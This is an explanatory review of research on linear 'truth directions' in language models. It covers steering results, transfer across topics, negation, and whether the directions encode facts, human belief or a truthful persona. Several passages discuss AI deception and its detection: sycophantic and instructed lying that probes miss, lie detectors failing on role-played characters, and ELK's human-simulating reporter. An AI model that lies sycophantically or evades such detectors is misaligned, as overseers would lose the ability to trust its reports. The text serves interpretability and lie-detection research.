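Li and colleagues tuned the strength of their shift by trial and error. Marks and Tegmark instead fixed the strength in advance, with a rule that makes different directions comparable. They scaled each direction θ so that adding it once to the average false activation gives the same probe score as the average true activation:

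probe score of (average false + θ) = probe score of average true

The mean-difference direction satisfies this rule automatically, because adding it to the false average gives the true average. For a trained probe, the researchers rescale the weights until the rule holds. In the earlier two-number example with three cities, both (2, 0) and (1, −1) already have the right length. Adding (1, −1) to the average false activation, (2, 2), gives (3, 1). The trained probe scores this at 2, the same as the average true activation, (4, 2).

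The prompt has the same form as in the patching experiment. Its two worked examples translate "fruta" as "goat", marked FALSE, and "carne" as "meat", marked TRUE. The statement the model has to label is also about a Spanish word, but most of the directions came from statements about cities or numbers.

For each statement, Marks and Tegmark computed an answer gap, the probability of TRUE minus the probability of FALSE. The gap is close to 1 if the model confidently answers TRUE and close to −1 if it confidently answers FALSE. They averaged the gaps over many statements and calculated the normalised indirect effect (NIE). For false statements, it is:

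NIE = (gap for false statements after steering − gap for false statements) / (gap for true statements − gap for false statements)

As an invented example, suppose the average gap is −0.6 for false statements and 0.7 for true ones, and steering moves the gap for false statements to 0.5. Steering has moved the gap by 0.5 − (−0.6) = 1.1, out of a normal difference of 0.7 − (−0.6) = 1.3, so the NIE is 1.1 / 1.3, or about 0.85. For true statements, the same calculation runs in the opposite direction. An NIE of 0 means steering had no effect, and an NIE of 1 means the model labels steered false statements TRUE as confidently as it labels unsteered true ones.

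The NIE is calculated from the average gap, so an NIE of 0.85 does not mean that 85% of the answers flipped. In the example, the average gap would be 0.5 if every false statement had a gap of 0.5, and all the answers would then be TRUE. It would also be 0.5 if three quarters of the statements had a gap of 1 and the rest were still at −1, but then only three quarters of the answers would be TRUE.

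The table shows the NIEs for Marks and Tegmark's two larger models, LLaMA-2 with 13 billion and 70 billion parameters.

| Statements used to find the direction | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | mean difference | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and their negations | logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
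| Cities and their negations | mean difference | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| "Larger than" | logistic regression | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| "Larger than" | mean difference | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | logistic regression | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 1.02 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | mean difference | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |

Logistic regression is the standard way to train a linear probe, but in the 13B model the mean difference beat it in every comparison, often by a wide margin. With cities and their negations, for example, the mean difference reached 0.85 and 0.97, while logistic regression reached 0.33 and 0.52. Yet the two kinds of probe were about equally accurate at classifying the Spanish translations. Accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how well a direction steers. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) likewise finds that some common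 probes favour directions the model doesn't use.

Truth directions can transfer between topics. A direction from sentences such as "Eighty-one is larger than fifty-four" closed 71% of the gap for false Spanish translations and 79% for true ones. The two topics share almost no vocabulary, so shared wording can't explain the transfer. However, a direction that Marks and Tegmark took from likely and unlikely text, without true or false labels, also had NIEs of 0.70 and 0.54 in the 13B model.

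Adding negations to the city statements improved steering, as one would expect if it removed the influence of simple associations between a city and a country. But adding "smaller than" statements to the "larger than" statements cut the mean difference's NIE in the 13B model from 0.71 to 0.26 for false statements, even though it made the probe more accurate on the translations. Marks and Tegmark call this drop surprising and don't have an explanation.

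The 70B model also responded unevenly. Steering moved true statements nearly all the way to FALSE (NIEs from 0.89 to 1.03) but false statements only part of the way to TRUE (0.54 to 0.81). An NIE above 1 means that the model rejected steered true statements more confidently than unsteered false ones. If the model simply read truth off this direction as a single quantity, the two effects would probably be more equal.

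### Replication and steering with several directions

In *MURANO*, Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues (August 2026) repeated the main experiment with their own software for studying language models' internals. They used LLaMA-2-13B and the direction from statements about cities and their negations, and steered at two token positions around the full stop in layers 8 to 14. They obtained NIEs of 0.88 for false statements and 0.98 for true ones, close to the original 0.85 and 0.97. Their probe accuracies matched less closely, differing by up to 10.5 percentage points. The steering result is thus reproducible, but the replication used the same older model and statements, so it doesn't show how widely the result applies.

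In *From Directions to Cones*, Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025) tested newer models from the Qwen2.5 family and Google's Gemma 2 family. They had the models answer "Yes" or "No", instead of TRUE or FALSE, to statements about cities, chemical elements and animals. They also investigated whether more than one direction can flip a model's answers.

To find more, they searched for up to five directions at right angles to each other. The search gradually adjusted the directions to meet three goals:

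- Adding a direction makes the model answer "Yes" to false statements.
- Removing whatever part of the activations lies along a direction makes the model answer "No" to true statements.
- The model's responses to unrelated instructions stay almost the same.

Yu and colleagues then mixed the directions in random positive proportions and tested whether the mixtures also worked. All such mixtures form a cone, which gives the method its name. The table shows the percentage of answers that switched. The one-direction column uses the ordinary mean difference.

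| Model | 1 direction | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 98.6 | 45.1 | 67.2 | 78.9 | 65.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 97.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 100 | 100 | 53.7 | 43.1 | 27.1 |

Steering with the mean difference alone switched nearly every answer in all five models, which extends the basic result beyond LLaMA. In the three larger models, mixtures of up to five directions worked almost as well. One direction in each set overlapped slightly with the mean difference, with a cosine similarity of at most 0.23 in Gemma-2-9B (1 means they point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles). The others had essentially no overlap with it.

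So a direction can flip a model's answers without being close to the average difference between true and false statements. Yu and colleagues suggest that the extra directions correspond to related features such as certainty, but haven't identified any. Alternatively, the search may have found several ways to control the answer that have little to do with how the model represents truth, because it rewarded any direction that produced the wanted "Yes" or "No".

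When Yu and colleagues let the models answer with any word, steering sometimes produced "Sí" or "Nein". This counts against the simplest version of this explanation, in which the directions only promote the English words "Yes" and "No". But the directions could still represent agreement and disagreement in general.

### Before and after post-training

Developers first train a base model to predict text. They then post-train it to be an assistant, for example on sample conversations and ratings of its answers. If truth directions appeared only during post-training, they might reflect what raters like to hear.

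In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared three versions of Llama-3.1-8B: the base model, a version trained on sample conversations, and the finished assistant. They first repeated the patching experiment on many pairs of statements. For statements about cities, the map of influential tokens and layers was almost identical in the base model and the assistant (correlation 0.99).

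They then steered each model with its own mean-difference direction and with the base model's. They divided the change from steering by the distance to complete certainty, whereas the NIE divides it by the normal gap between true and false statements. With the invented numbers from above, their measure would be 1.1 / 1.6 = 0.69 instead of 0.85, so their figures are lower than NIEs for the same change.

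On statements about cities, steering the assistant along the base model's truth direction had an effect of 0.90, compared with 0.88 for the assistant's own truth direction. On Spanish translations, the effects were 0.81 and 0.84. The two directions' effects never differed by more than 0.04 across six topics, and Du and colleagues found the same pattern in Mistral's models. By contrast, the assistant's own refusal direction made it refuse every harmless request in the test, while the base model's refusal direction made it refuse only 8%.

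Truth directions therefore seem to form mainly while a model learns to predict text, before anyone rates its answers, so they are unlikely to represent only what raters prefer. But text contains facts, beliefs and assertions, so the directions could still represent the world, human belief or text.

The directions Du and colleagues found could partly represent "about to answer TRUE" instead of anything about the statement. They recorded activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers, and Marks and Tegmark's patching experiment showed that activations there already contain the answer, at least in later layers. *How Context Shapes Truth* has a similar problem, because its directions also come from the last token of a prompt, in this case one that instructs the model to support or refute the statement. Marks and Tegmark avoided this by recording activations at the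 end of the statement, without asking the model to judge it.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) reports that post-training changes how models represent some kinds of falsehood. One kind is sycophantic lying, in which a model gives up its original answer to agree with the user. Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements detected it with an AUC of 0.74 in the base version of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, but only 0.62 in the assistant version. The stability that Du and colleagues found may therefore be limited to plain factual statements.

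Ying and colleagues also separated general truth directions from specialised ones. They trained a probe on several kinds of truth at once, including definitions, empirical facts, logic and fiction, then removed its direction from the activations and trained another. After removing four general directions, they still found directions that worked for one kind of truth but barely for the others.

When Ying and colleagues steered with the specialised directions, the model became more confident in correct answers relative to incorrect ones, while a general direction made it slightly less confident. This seems to conflict with Marks and Tegmark's finding that a direction computed from number comparisons can flip a model's labels for statements about Spanish translations. However, a mean difference from one topic can contain both general and specialised parts, and raising a model's confidence in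 a correct answer is a different task from changing its label for a statement it has just read. Ying and colleagues conclude that models encode general truth directions but may not use them to produce true answers.

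## The view that the direction represents facts about the world

Li and colleagues concluded from their work on inference-time intervention that pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, gives it "a world model of real-world truths", even when its answers are false. On this view, truth directions resemble the Othello model's internal representation of the board. A model can predict text about cities or planets more easily if it represents where the cities are and how the planets move. Training therefore builds a record of such facts, and the direction reflects whether a statement agrees with that record.

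Li and colleagues found that probes on LLaMA-7B identified true answers far more often than the model wrote them, which fits this view. The best evidence, though, is that a direction found on one topic also works on unrelated topics.

### Transfer between unrelated topics

Marks and Tegmark trained probes on statements that one number is larger or smaller than another, then tested them on statements about Spanish translations. In the models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, the probes were over 95% accurate with all three training methods.

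If a model instead represented correctness separately for each topic, with one direction for correct comparisons and another for correct translations, nothing would make the two directions similar. An activation in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers, and two random directions in that space typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/√4096, or 0.016, which is almost a right angle. A probe for number comparisons would then score about 50% on translations. Cues such as the size of the first number can't explain the transfer either, because size has no bearing on whether a translation is right, even for a number word such as "uno". The model must be computing something that correlates with truth in both topics.

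The result also holds in a newer model. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe in Llama-3.1-8B on single sums such as "37 + 15 = 52". The probe had an average AUC of 0.96 on plain, negated and combined statements about cities, but transfer breaks down for statements whose truth takes several steps to compute. Bao and colleagues found that probes trained on plain statements also work on answers to exam and trivia questions.

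Larger models seem to represent truth more abstractly. Marks and Tegmark found that in the smallest LLaMA-2 model, with 7 billion parameters, number comparisons cluster by surface features, such as whether they contain "eighty". In the 13-billion-parameter model, true comparisons separate from false ones, but in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" statements. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the direction is the same for both kinds of statement.

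Transfer is strong evidence for a shared variable, but much weaker evidence that the variable is truth. Informed people believe both the true comparisons and the true translations, so a direction representing common belief would transfer just as well.

### How next-word training could produce a truth direction

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) suggests why a model trained only to predict text might keep track of truth. Its truth co-occurrence hypothesis is that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. For example, a text that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to add that the Earth is flat, so a model that represents the first claim as false can predict the second more easily.

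They tested the idea in a very small transformer. Each training example has four tokens: a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute, such as "capital of France, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British". With probability ρ, both attributes are correct. Otherwise, both are random. When the model predicts the last token, its input already includes the first subject and its correct or random attribute.

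The benefit of using this information can be calculated. A model's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, and training lowers the average loss. A model that ignores the first pair has to hedge. It gives the correct second attribute a probability of about ρ and spreads the remaining 1 − ρ over all the others. A model that tracks truth can give the correct attribute a probability of nearly 1 after a true pair, and spread its guesses evenly after a false one. With many possible attributes, the average saving is:

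H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂ (1 − ρ)

The saving is 1 bit per prediction if half of the examples are true, 0.72 bits if 80% are true and 0.08 bits if 99% are true. It is largest when true and false examples are equally common, and it reaches zero only when all the examples are true or all are false.

The trained model detects falsehood by cancellation. In a simplified version, the subject "France" adds "Paris" to the residual stream and subtracts "France". The attribute "Paris" does the reverse, adding "France" and subtracting "Paris". After a true pair, everything cancels. After the false pair "France, Rome", four items remain:

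−France + Paris + Italy − Rome

The model then applies normalisation, a standard step that rescales each list of numbers to a fixed length. After a false pair, the leftovers take up much of that length, so the model's memory of the second attribute shrinks and its prediction becomes less certain. After a true pair, that memory takes up more of the length, and the prediction is confident. Ravfogel and colleagues proved that normalisation is also why a linear probe can separate true pairs from false ones in this model.

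The model learned in two phases. In a version with 512 subjects and 99% true examples, it memorised the correct attributes within about 1,000 training batches. At that stage it predicted the correct second attribute even after a false first one. The truth direction appeared abruptly after about 7,500 batches, around the time the model became less confident after false pairs. Small transformers trained on English sentences went through the same two phases.

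Llama-3-8B behaves as the hypothesis predicts. When completing a sentence about which language someone speaks, the model was 4.55 times as likely to give the correct answer after two true sentences as after two false ones. Steering along the mean difference tended to raise the probability of the correct answer, even after false sentences.

The evidence that falsehoods cluster in real text is weaker. Ravfogel and colleagues used 2,913 news articles with labelled events, and found that two events from the same article were both "certain-false" about twice as often as chance predicts. But this label is for events that the text presents as not having happened. The collapse in an accurate report that a bridge did not collapse would be labelled "certain-false", so the result may be poor evidence that false claims cluster.

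The experiments also don't explain transfer across topics, because Ravfogel and colleagues trained each English-language model on a single relation, such as where people work. The hypothesis does give a reason to expect such transfer, since a falsehood about one topic can be a sign of a falsehood about another.

A bigger problem for this view is that "truth" in these experiments means the attribute that appears most often with a subject in the training data. If most of the training examples gave Rome as the capital of France, the same mechanism would treat the claim that Paris is the capital as false. The account therefore explains a direction for facts about the world only to the extent that true claims appear more often in text than competing false ones.

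### Negated statements

The best-known objection to this view is that truth probes can fail on negated statements. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested probes that Azaria and Mitchell had trained only on affirmative statements, and found that they failed on negated ones. The probes may therefore have detected only which things belong together, such as Paris and France. The model was LLaMA-30B, according to the summary post *Still no lie detector for LLMs*.

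*Truth is Universal* answers this objection with two directions. A general direction, G, points from false to true for all statements. A polarity-sensitive direction, P, does the same for affirmative statements but is reversed for negated ones. Measured from the average for the topic, the activations are approximately:

| Statement | Label | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| "Paris is in France" | true | G + P |
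| "Paris is in Japan" | false | −G − P |
| "Paris is not in Japan" | true | G − P |
| "Paris is not in France" | false | −G + P |

P is positive whenever the two places belong together, whatever the statement says about them. Marks and Tegmark had suspected that such a feature existed and called it "close association".

A probe trained only on affirmative statements finds the direction G + P, because the two parts always occur together in its training data. Its performance on negated statements depends on which part is longer. Suppose G and P are at right angles, with lengths 1 and 2. "Paris is in France" scores 1 + 4 = 5, but "Paris is not in Japan" scores 1 − 4 = −3, so the probe gets negated statements backwards. If the lengths are equal, it can't separate true negated statements from false ones, and if G is longer, it classifies them correctly.

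All three outcomes occur at different layers within one model. In layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B, Poulis and colleagues found that a probe trained on affirmative statements about cities almost always ranked false negated statements above true ones. At layer 7, P accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and G for about 10%. At layer 12, which *Truth is Universal* analysed, each accounted for about 33%. In later layers G dominated, and the probe worked on negated statements. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-direction picture describes a stage in the model's processing. Marks and Tegmark saw a similar change across the layers of LLaMA-2-13B, where the directions for statements about cities and for their negations started out opposite, became perpendicular and finally lined up.

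*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) reports the reversal in a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. A direction derived from affirmative statements had an AUC of 0.981 on other affirmative statements and 0.079 on negated ones. The general direction had an AUC of 0.954 on the negated statements.

Truth probes generalize better to negated statements in more capable models. Bao and colleagues trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes beat chance on none of the topics in Llama-2-7B, on four in Llama-3.1-8B and on all six in the 70-billion-parameter assistant version of Llama 3.1. Beating chance is a weak test, but the trend suggests that failure on negated statements is due more to weak models than to probing.

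The general direction also works on statements unlike those used to find it. In *Truth is Universal*, a classifier based on it was 94% accurate on topics left out of its training, and only a few percentage points less accurate in German than in English. Similar pairs of directions appeared in Gemma, Mistral and LLaMA-2 models.

Evidence that the direction handles "not" correctly is a good reply to the objection as Levinstein and Herrmann first raised it, because association can't explain that. Negation also weakens the link between truth and likely text. But the evidence doesn't count against the view that the direction represents human belief, because people who believe that Paris is in France also reject the statement that it isn't.

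### Different directions for different tasks

If truth is a single variable, truth directions from different tasks should be similar. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) found that they mostly aren't. The researchers had three models answer questions from seven datasets covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and mathematics. Another language model judged whether each answer was correct, and the researchers trained probes to predict this from the activations at the end of the answer.

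In Qwen2.5-7B, probes transferred between three sets that rely on recalling facts, but mostly failed to transfer between these and the biology or mathematics sets. Most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity below 0.5. Training on six sets didn't produce a good probe for the seventh, and neither did the best weighted combination of the other six directions. Azizian and colleagues conclude that models have several "geometries of truth" that can't be reconciled. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) reports even lower similarities in five models, with no pair of directions exceeding 0.31 across science questions, biology questions and TruthfulQA.

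Azizian and colleagues' result conflicts less with Marks and Tegmark's than it seems to, because their probes predict whether the model's own answer is correct, while Marks and Tegmark's classify statements that someone else wrote. Signs that a model is likely to succeed, such as recognising a name or completing a calculation cleanly, may well differ from task to task even if the model represents the truth of finished statements in one way. "Orthogonal" is also a strong word for cosine similarities below 0.5, since a cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees and random directions in this model's 3,584-dimensional space would typically have a similarity of about 0.017.

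Ying and colleagues criticise the measure itself. Ordinary cosine similarity counts every dimension equally, but activations vary a lot along some directions and hardly at all along others. Take two invented probes with weights (1, 10) and (1, −10), and suppose that the first number in the activations has a variance of 100 and the second a variance of 0.01. The ordinary cosine is (1 − 100)/101 = −0.98, so the probes look like opposites. Yet they give almost the same scores, because the second number barely changes. Weighting each product by the variance gives:

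(1 × 1 × 100 − 10 × 10 × 0.01) / (1 × 1 × 100 + 10 × 10 × 0.01) = 99/101 = 0.98

In experiments by Azizian and colleagues, a measure of this kind explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. Low cosine similarity is therefore weak evidence that two directions are unrelated. But they also found that the probes failed on other tasks, and a better measure of similarity doesn't fix that.

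Ying and colleagues explain such failures with their truthfulness spectrum hypothesis, under which general and narrow truth directions coexist. A probe trained on one domain may pick up a mixture of both, and the narrow part can then make it fail on other domains. Their evidence for a general direction is that a probe trained on all their domains at once works well on each of them.

That evidence is weaker than it looks, because a probe can combine separate truth directions for different domains. For example, a model could represent mathematical truth only by the first number in its activation vector and historical truth only by the second. True and false mathematical statements might then lie at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and historical ones at (0, 1) and (0, −1). A probe with weights (1, 1) would classify all four correctly, even though the domains share no truth variable. Ying and colleagues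 accept that their general directions could be such combinations. Azizian and colleagues found that a probe trained on all seven tasks did about as well as the sum of seven separate probes, which is what such a combination would produce. Success on a topic absent from the probe's training data is better evidence for a shared variable, because training could not have added a separate part for that topic.

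### Five types of truth and two kinds of lying

Ying and colleagues also tested transfer of this stricter kind. They built sets for five types of truth:

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Definitional | "A triangle has three sides" |
| Empirical | "Water boils at 100°C at sea level" |
| Logical | "If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C" |
| Fictional | "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" |
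| Ethical | "I told the jury the correct information" |

Google's Gemini 3 Pro generated about 1,200 statements for each of the first four types, half of them false, and the researchers removed poor or ambiguous ones. The ethical set has 4,000 short descriptions of actions from an existing dataset, each labelled by whether people generally regard the action as acceptable. In a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, probes trained on any one type worked well on the other four. A probe trained on definitional statements, for example, had an AUC of 0.99 on empirical ones.

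The same probes had an AUC of only about 0.55 on two kinds of lying, one of which was sycophantic. The researchers first recorded the model's answers to science and mathematics questions, then asked again with a biography of a supposed expert who preferred a particular answer. They compared cases in which the model switched to the expert's choice, wrong or right, with cases in which it kept its original answer. Results were similar when they used only questions that the model had originally answered correctly, so that every sycophantic answer was false and every honest one was true. A direction for facts about the world should have separated these answers. The probes may have failed because the answers are only letters, such as "(D)", which are true or false only in combination with a difficult question.

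In the other kind, expectation-inverted lying, the researchers told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. False statements then met the user's expectations, so the researchers labelled true statements as lies. A probe that tracked literal truth would get these labels backwards, with an AUC near 0, and a probe that tracked honesty relative to the instruction would have an AUC near 1. The probes' AUC was about 0.55, close to chance, so they did neither. The instruction to pretend seems to have disrupted the separation between true and false statements, although the facts had not changed.

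Ying and colleagues then tested whether Llama-3.1-8B uses the directions to answer questions. They took 1,024 factual questions and paired each correct answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name. They measured how steering changed this difference:

log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer)

Most of the narrow directions improved the log odds of the correct answer, with an average change of +0.05, while the general direction changed them by −0.07. If these are natural logarithms, the narrow directions raised the odds by about 5% on average and the general direction lowered them by about 7%. The general direction raised the probability of both answers, but it raised the wrong answer's more.

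A strong version of the world reading, in which the model uses one general record of truth for every answer, would predict a clear improvement from the general direction. However, that direction's training data included sycophantic lying, and the direction for sycophancy alone did even more harm, so the general direction may have been a poor mixture. The effects are also tiny, and Ying and colleagues point out that steering changed the model's confidence without reliably changing its answers. This is much weaker evidence than the large flips that Marks and Tegmark produced.

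### Facts about fictional worlds

Probes trained on empirical facts also rank "Captain America's real name is Steve Rogers" above "Captain America's real name is Tony Stark". This is a difficulty for the view that the direction represents facts about the world, because Captain America does not exist. Both statements would arguably be false under TruthfulQA's rule that a claim is false if it holds only within a tradition.

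Defenders can reply that readers understand such sentences as being about the story. "In the comics, Captain America's real name is Steve Rogers" is an ordinary fact about some books, and a good record of the world would include it. The belief reading also has to assume the implied "in the comics", since hardly anybody believes that Captain America exists. The text reading doesn't, because plenty of text says that Steve Rogers is Captain America without adding those words.

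The experiment can't show whether the model treats fictional and real truths alike. An AUC measures only how often true statements rank above false ones within a set, and every statement in this set is about fiction. The probe could give all of them low scores and still rank them correctly. Statements whose truth differs between the story and the real world, such as "Hobbits have lived on Earth", would be more informative.

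Text can also describe an invented situation. *Truth is Universal* tested its classifier on role-played conversations, including one in which an estate agent denies that a house has termites. The reply is a lie only because the prompt states that the house has them. The classifier was trained on simple factual statements about topics such as cities and animals, but it still distinguished clear lies from clear truthful replies with 94% accuracy. The direction may therefore represent whether a statement fits the situation the model is currently processing, with the real world as the default when the text describes no other.

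This would help explain why probes work poorly when a model plays someone with false beliefs. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 responses from three models playing characters such as conspiracy theorists, and tested eight published probes on them. Many of the probes failed, especially at separating correct from incorrect answers given by the same character. A direction that represented facts about the world independently of the speaker should have separated them.

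## The view that the direction represents what people believe

Many probes fail when a model plays a conspiracy theorist, so a truth direction might represent somebody's beliefs instead of facts about the world. The simplest argument for this view follows from how researchers compute the direction.

### Two sets of labels, one direction

The labels used to calculate a mean-difference direction only sort the statements into two groups. If people believe every true statement in the set and reject every false one, sorting by belief produces the same groups as sorting by truth, and therefore the same averages and the same direction. Steering along that direction would cause the same flips for each statement, so a study of "believed" statements would have reported the same effects as Marks and Tegmark did. Trained probes have the same problem because they learn from the same two groups.

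Besides common belief, Marks and Tegmark mention "verifiable" and "uncontroversial" as properties that fit their labels equally well.

A model might also represent both truth and belief. Suppose that activations contain one part, T, that is positive for true statements and negative for false ones, and another part, B, that does the same for believed and disbelieved ones:

| Statement | True? | Believed? | Activation |
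|---|---|---|---|
| "Chicago is in the United States" | yes | yes | T + B |
| "Chicago is in Canada" | no | no | −T − B |
| A popular misconception | no | yes | −T + B |
| A truth that most people reject | yes | no | T − B |

Plain statements fall only in the first two rows, and the difference between those rows' means is 2T + 2B. If adding this difference flips an answer, later layers could be using T, B or both.

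Including a few misconceptions in the set does little to separate truth from belief. If the two differ on 5% of the statements in each group, the average true statement lies at T + 0.9B, and the mean difference is 2T + 1.8B. B drops out completely only if they differ on half of the statements.

### Reporting the facts or simulating a human

Researchers worried about this before anyone had steered along a truth direction. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI system that guards a diamond. One part of the system predicts what a security camera will show after each possible action. Another part, the reporter, answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People train the reporter on simple cases where they are confident about what happened.

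Two different reporters would do equally well in this training. A "direct translator" translates the predicting part's information about the room into human terms. A "human simulator" predicts what a person would conclude from watching the video. Their answers differ only when the video would fool people, for example because a thief has tampered with the camera in a way nobody can see. The training data contain no such cases. If the labellers make mistakes, the human simulator does better in training because it reproduces them.

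A truth probe is also a reporter, so the same doubt applies to it. But a linear probe is too simple to simulate a person, so it can report human beliefs only if the language model already represents them.

The direction quite likely represents what people believe, since a model can predict what people write more easily if it tracks their beliefs. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) reports that linear probes can read from a model's attention heads both what a character in a story believes and what an all-knowing observer would believe. The probes generally worked better for the observer's beliefs.

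### Whose beliefs?

"What people believe" can mean at least three things:

- **Popular belief:** what most people, or many of them, hold true.
- **Expert consensus:** what people who know the subject hold true.
- **The speaker's belief:** what the person who is speaking or writing holds true.

All three agree that Chicago is not in Canada, but they differ on "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves". Many people today have never heard of the aether, physicists reject it, and Charles Darwin would probably have accepted it.

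TruthfulQA offers some evidence about popular belief, because its labels contradict common misconceptions. The best probe that Li and colleagues trained labelled most of the answers correctly, but this doesn't rule out a direction for popular belief. In the notation above, true answers to such questions lie at T − B and false ones at −T + B. Even if the model had no T, a probe could succeed by learning −B, which means treating popular claims as false.

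Steering gives better evidence. The popular answer to an ordinary question is usually right, so steering a model along −B should make it less accurate on such questions. But steering along Li and colleagues' TruthfulQA directions slightly raised accuracy on them, so those directions seem to represent more than the opposite of popular belief.

TruthfulQA is also an imperfect test of popular belief, because its questions only need to mislead some people, and most people may well believe the true answer to many of them. It can't test whether the direction represents expert consensus rather than truth, because its labels follow that consensus.

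### Models that answer wrongly for one speaker

Language models represent what a named speaker thinks, sometimes more prominently than the correct answer. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) gave DeepMind's Chinchilla model film reviews, each with a randomly chosen opinion from an expert named Alice on whether the review was positive or negative. They applied contrast-consistent search and two other methods that look for a direction without labels. The methods found the direction for Alice's opinion and failed to detect whether the reviews were actually positive. In a plot of the activations, the main split was by Alice's opinion, with a smaller split by the review's actual sentiment within each half.

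Farquhar and colleagues also proved that contrast-consistent search does not inherently favour truth over other properties. The method pairs each question with the answers "yes" and "no", and trains a probe to give one answer a probability near 1 and the other near 0. A probe can do this perfectly with any property of the question, by giving "yes" a probability of 1 if the question has the property and "no" a probability of 1 if it doesn't. When Farquhar and colleagues added "Banana" to half of their prompts and "Shed" to the other half, the methods they tested often found that difference instead of the right answer.

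Labels help with this problem. Alice's opinions are random, so they are split about evenly between positive and negative reviews and cancel out when the mean of one group is subtracted from the mean of the other. But they would not cancel out if Alice were usually right, as speakers usually are about plain facts.

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, tested labelled directions with a speaker who is often wrong. They fine-tuned eight models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, separately on each of 12 tasks. The resulting 96 "quirky" models learned to answer correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice and to make a systematic mistake when it contains the name Bob. For example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, and he says a city is in the northern hemisphere if it lies east of Greenwich.

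The researchers trained probes only on prompts with Alice's name, where the correct answer is also the one that the model gives. A probe could therefore learn either "this is correct" or "the current speaker would say this". They then applied the probes to prompts with Bob's name, where the two differ, and calculated how much of the difference between Bob and Alice each probe recovered:

share recovered = (probe's AUC − Bob's AUC) / (Alice's AUC − Bob's AUC)

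A share of 0% means the probe is no better a guide to the truth than Bob's answers, and 100% means it is as good as Alice's. In the middle layers, the best method recovered 89% of the gap between them and the mean difference recovered 76%. In a harder test, Mallen and colleagues trained probes on Alice's easiest questions and tested them on Bob's hardest. The best method had an AUC of 0.79, compared with 0.53 for Bob and 0.87 for Alice, so it recovered about 75% of the gap.

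These results are strong evidence against the idea that the direction represents the current speaker's belief, at least in the middle layers. The wording of some tasks makes the results more striking. On the hemisphere task, the question is whether *Bob* thinks that a city is in the north, so Bob's mistaken answer is the right reply, yet the best method still recovered 91% of the difference. In later layers, though, probes sometimes matched the model's answer instead of the facts.

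A direction that passes this test could still represent what a particular or typical person believes, regardless of who is speaking. Mallen and colleagues had considered several hypotheses beforehand. In one, a model always represents every character's answers. In another, it centrally represents the truth, or what some typical person thinks, and adjusts its output to suit the speaker. A direction for Alice's answers, or for a typical person's, would pass the test as well as a direction for truth.

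Most of this evidence comes from reading activations, but Mallen and colleagues also ran a small steering experiment on Bob's prompts. They replaced each activation h with its mirror image:

h′ = h − 2⟨h − μ, w⟩w

Here μ is the average activation and w is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1. The term in angle brackets is how far h lies from the average along w, so an activation 3 units on the true side ends up 3 units on the false side. Mean-difference directions changed the answers much more than trained probes did. But the effect was fairly small in the middle layers, where the probes depended least on the speaker. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a direction that doesn't depend on the speaker also controls the answers.

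### Truthfulness as a type of author

A direction could also represent the type of speaker. In *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) observe that some sources, such as the BBC and the New York Times, share many beliefs and a similar style, and they call such a group of authors a "persona". They hypothesize that a model infers from a text whether its author belongs to a truthful group, represents this in its activations, and continues the text to match. "True" would then mean something like "what a reliable author would write".

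Two of their experiments used Alpaca, one of the models that Li and colleagues steered. In the first, they recorded the model's activations while it read a TruthfulQA question. A probe used these activations to predict whether the model's answer would be truthful, with an F1 score (a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms) of about 65%. The model had not yet written its answer, so the probe must have relied on something in the question.

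In the second, they fine-tuned Alpaca on true answers to some TruthfulQA questions and tested it on 164 others about unrelated facts. The share of truthful answers rose from 39% to 74%. It fell to 10% when they trained the model on false answers instead, and to 24% when they trained it on ordinary trivia questions. The model couldn't have learned the test answers from the training answers, so Joshi and colleagues conclude that the training moved it towards a truthful persona.

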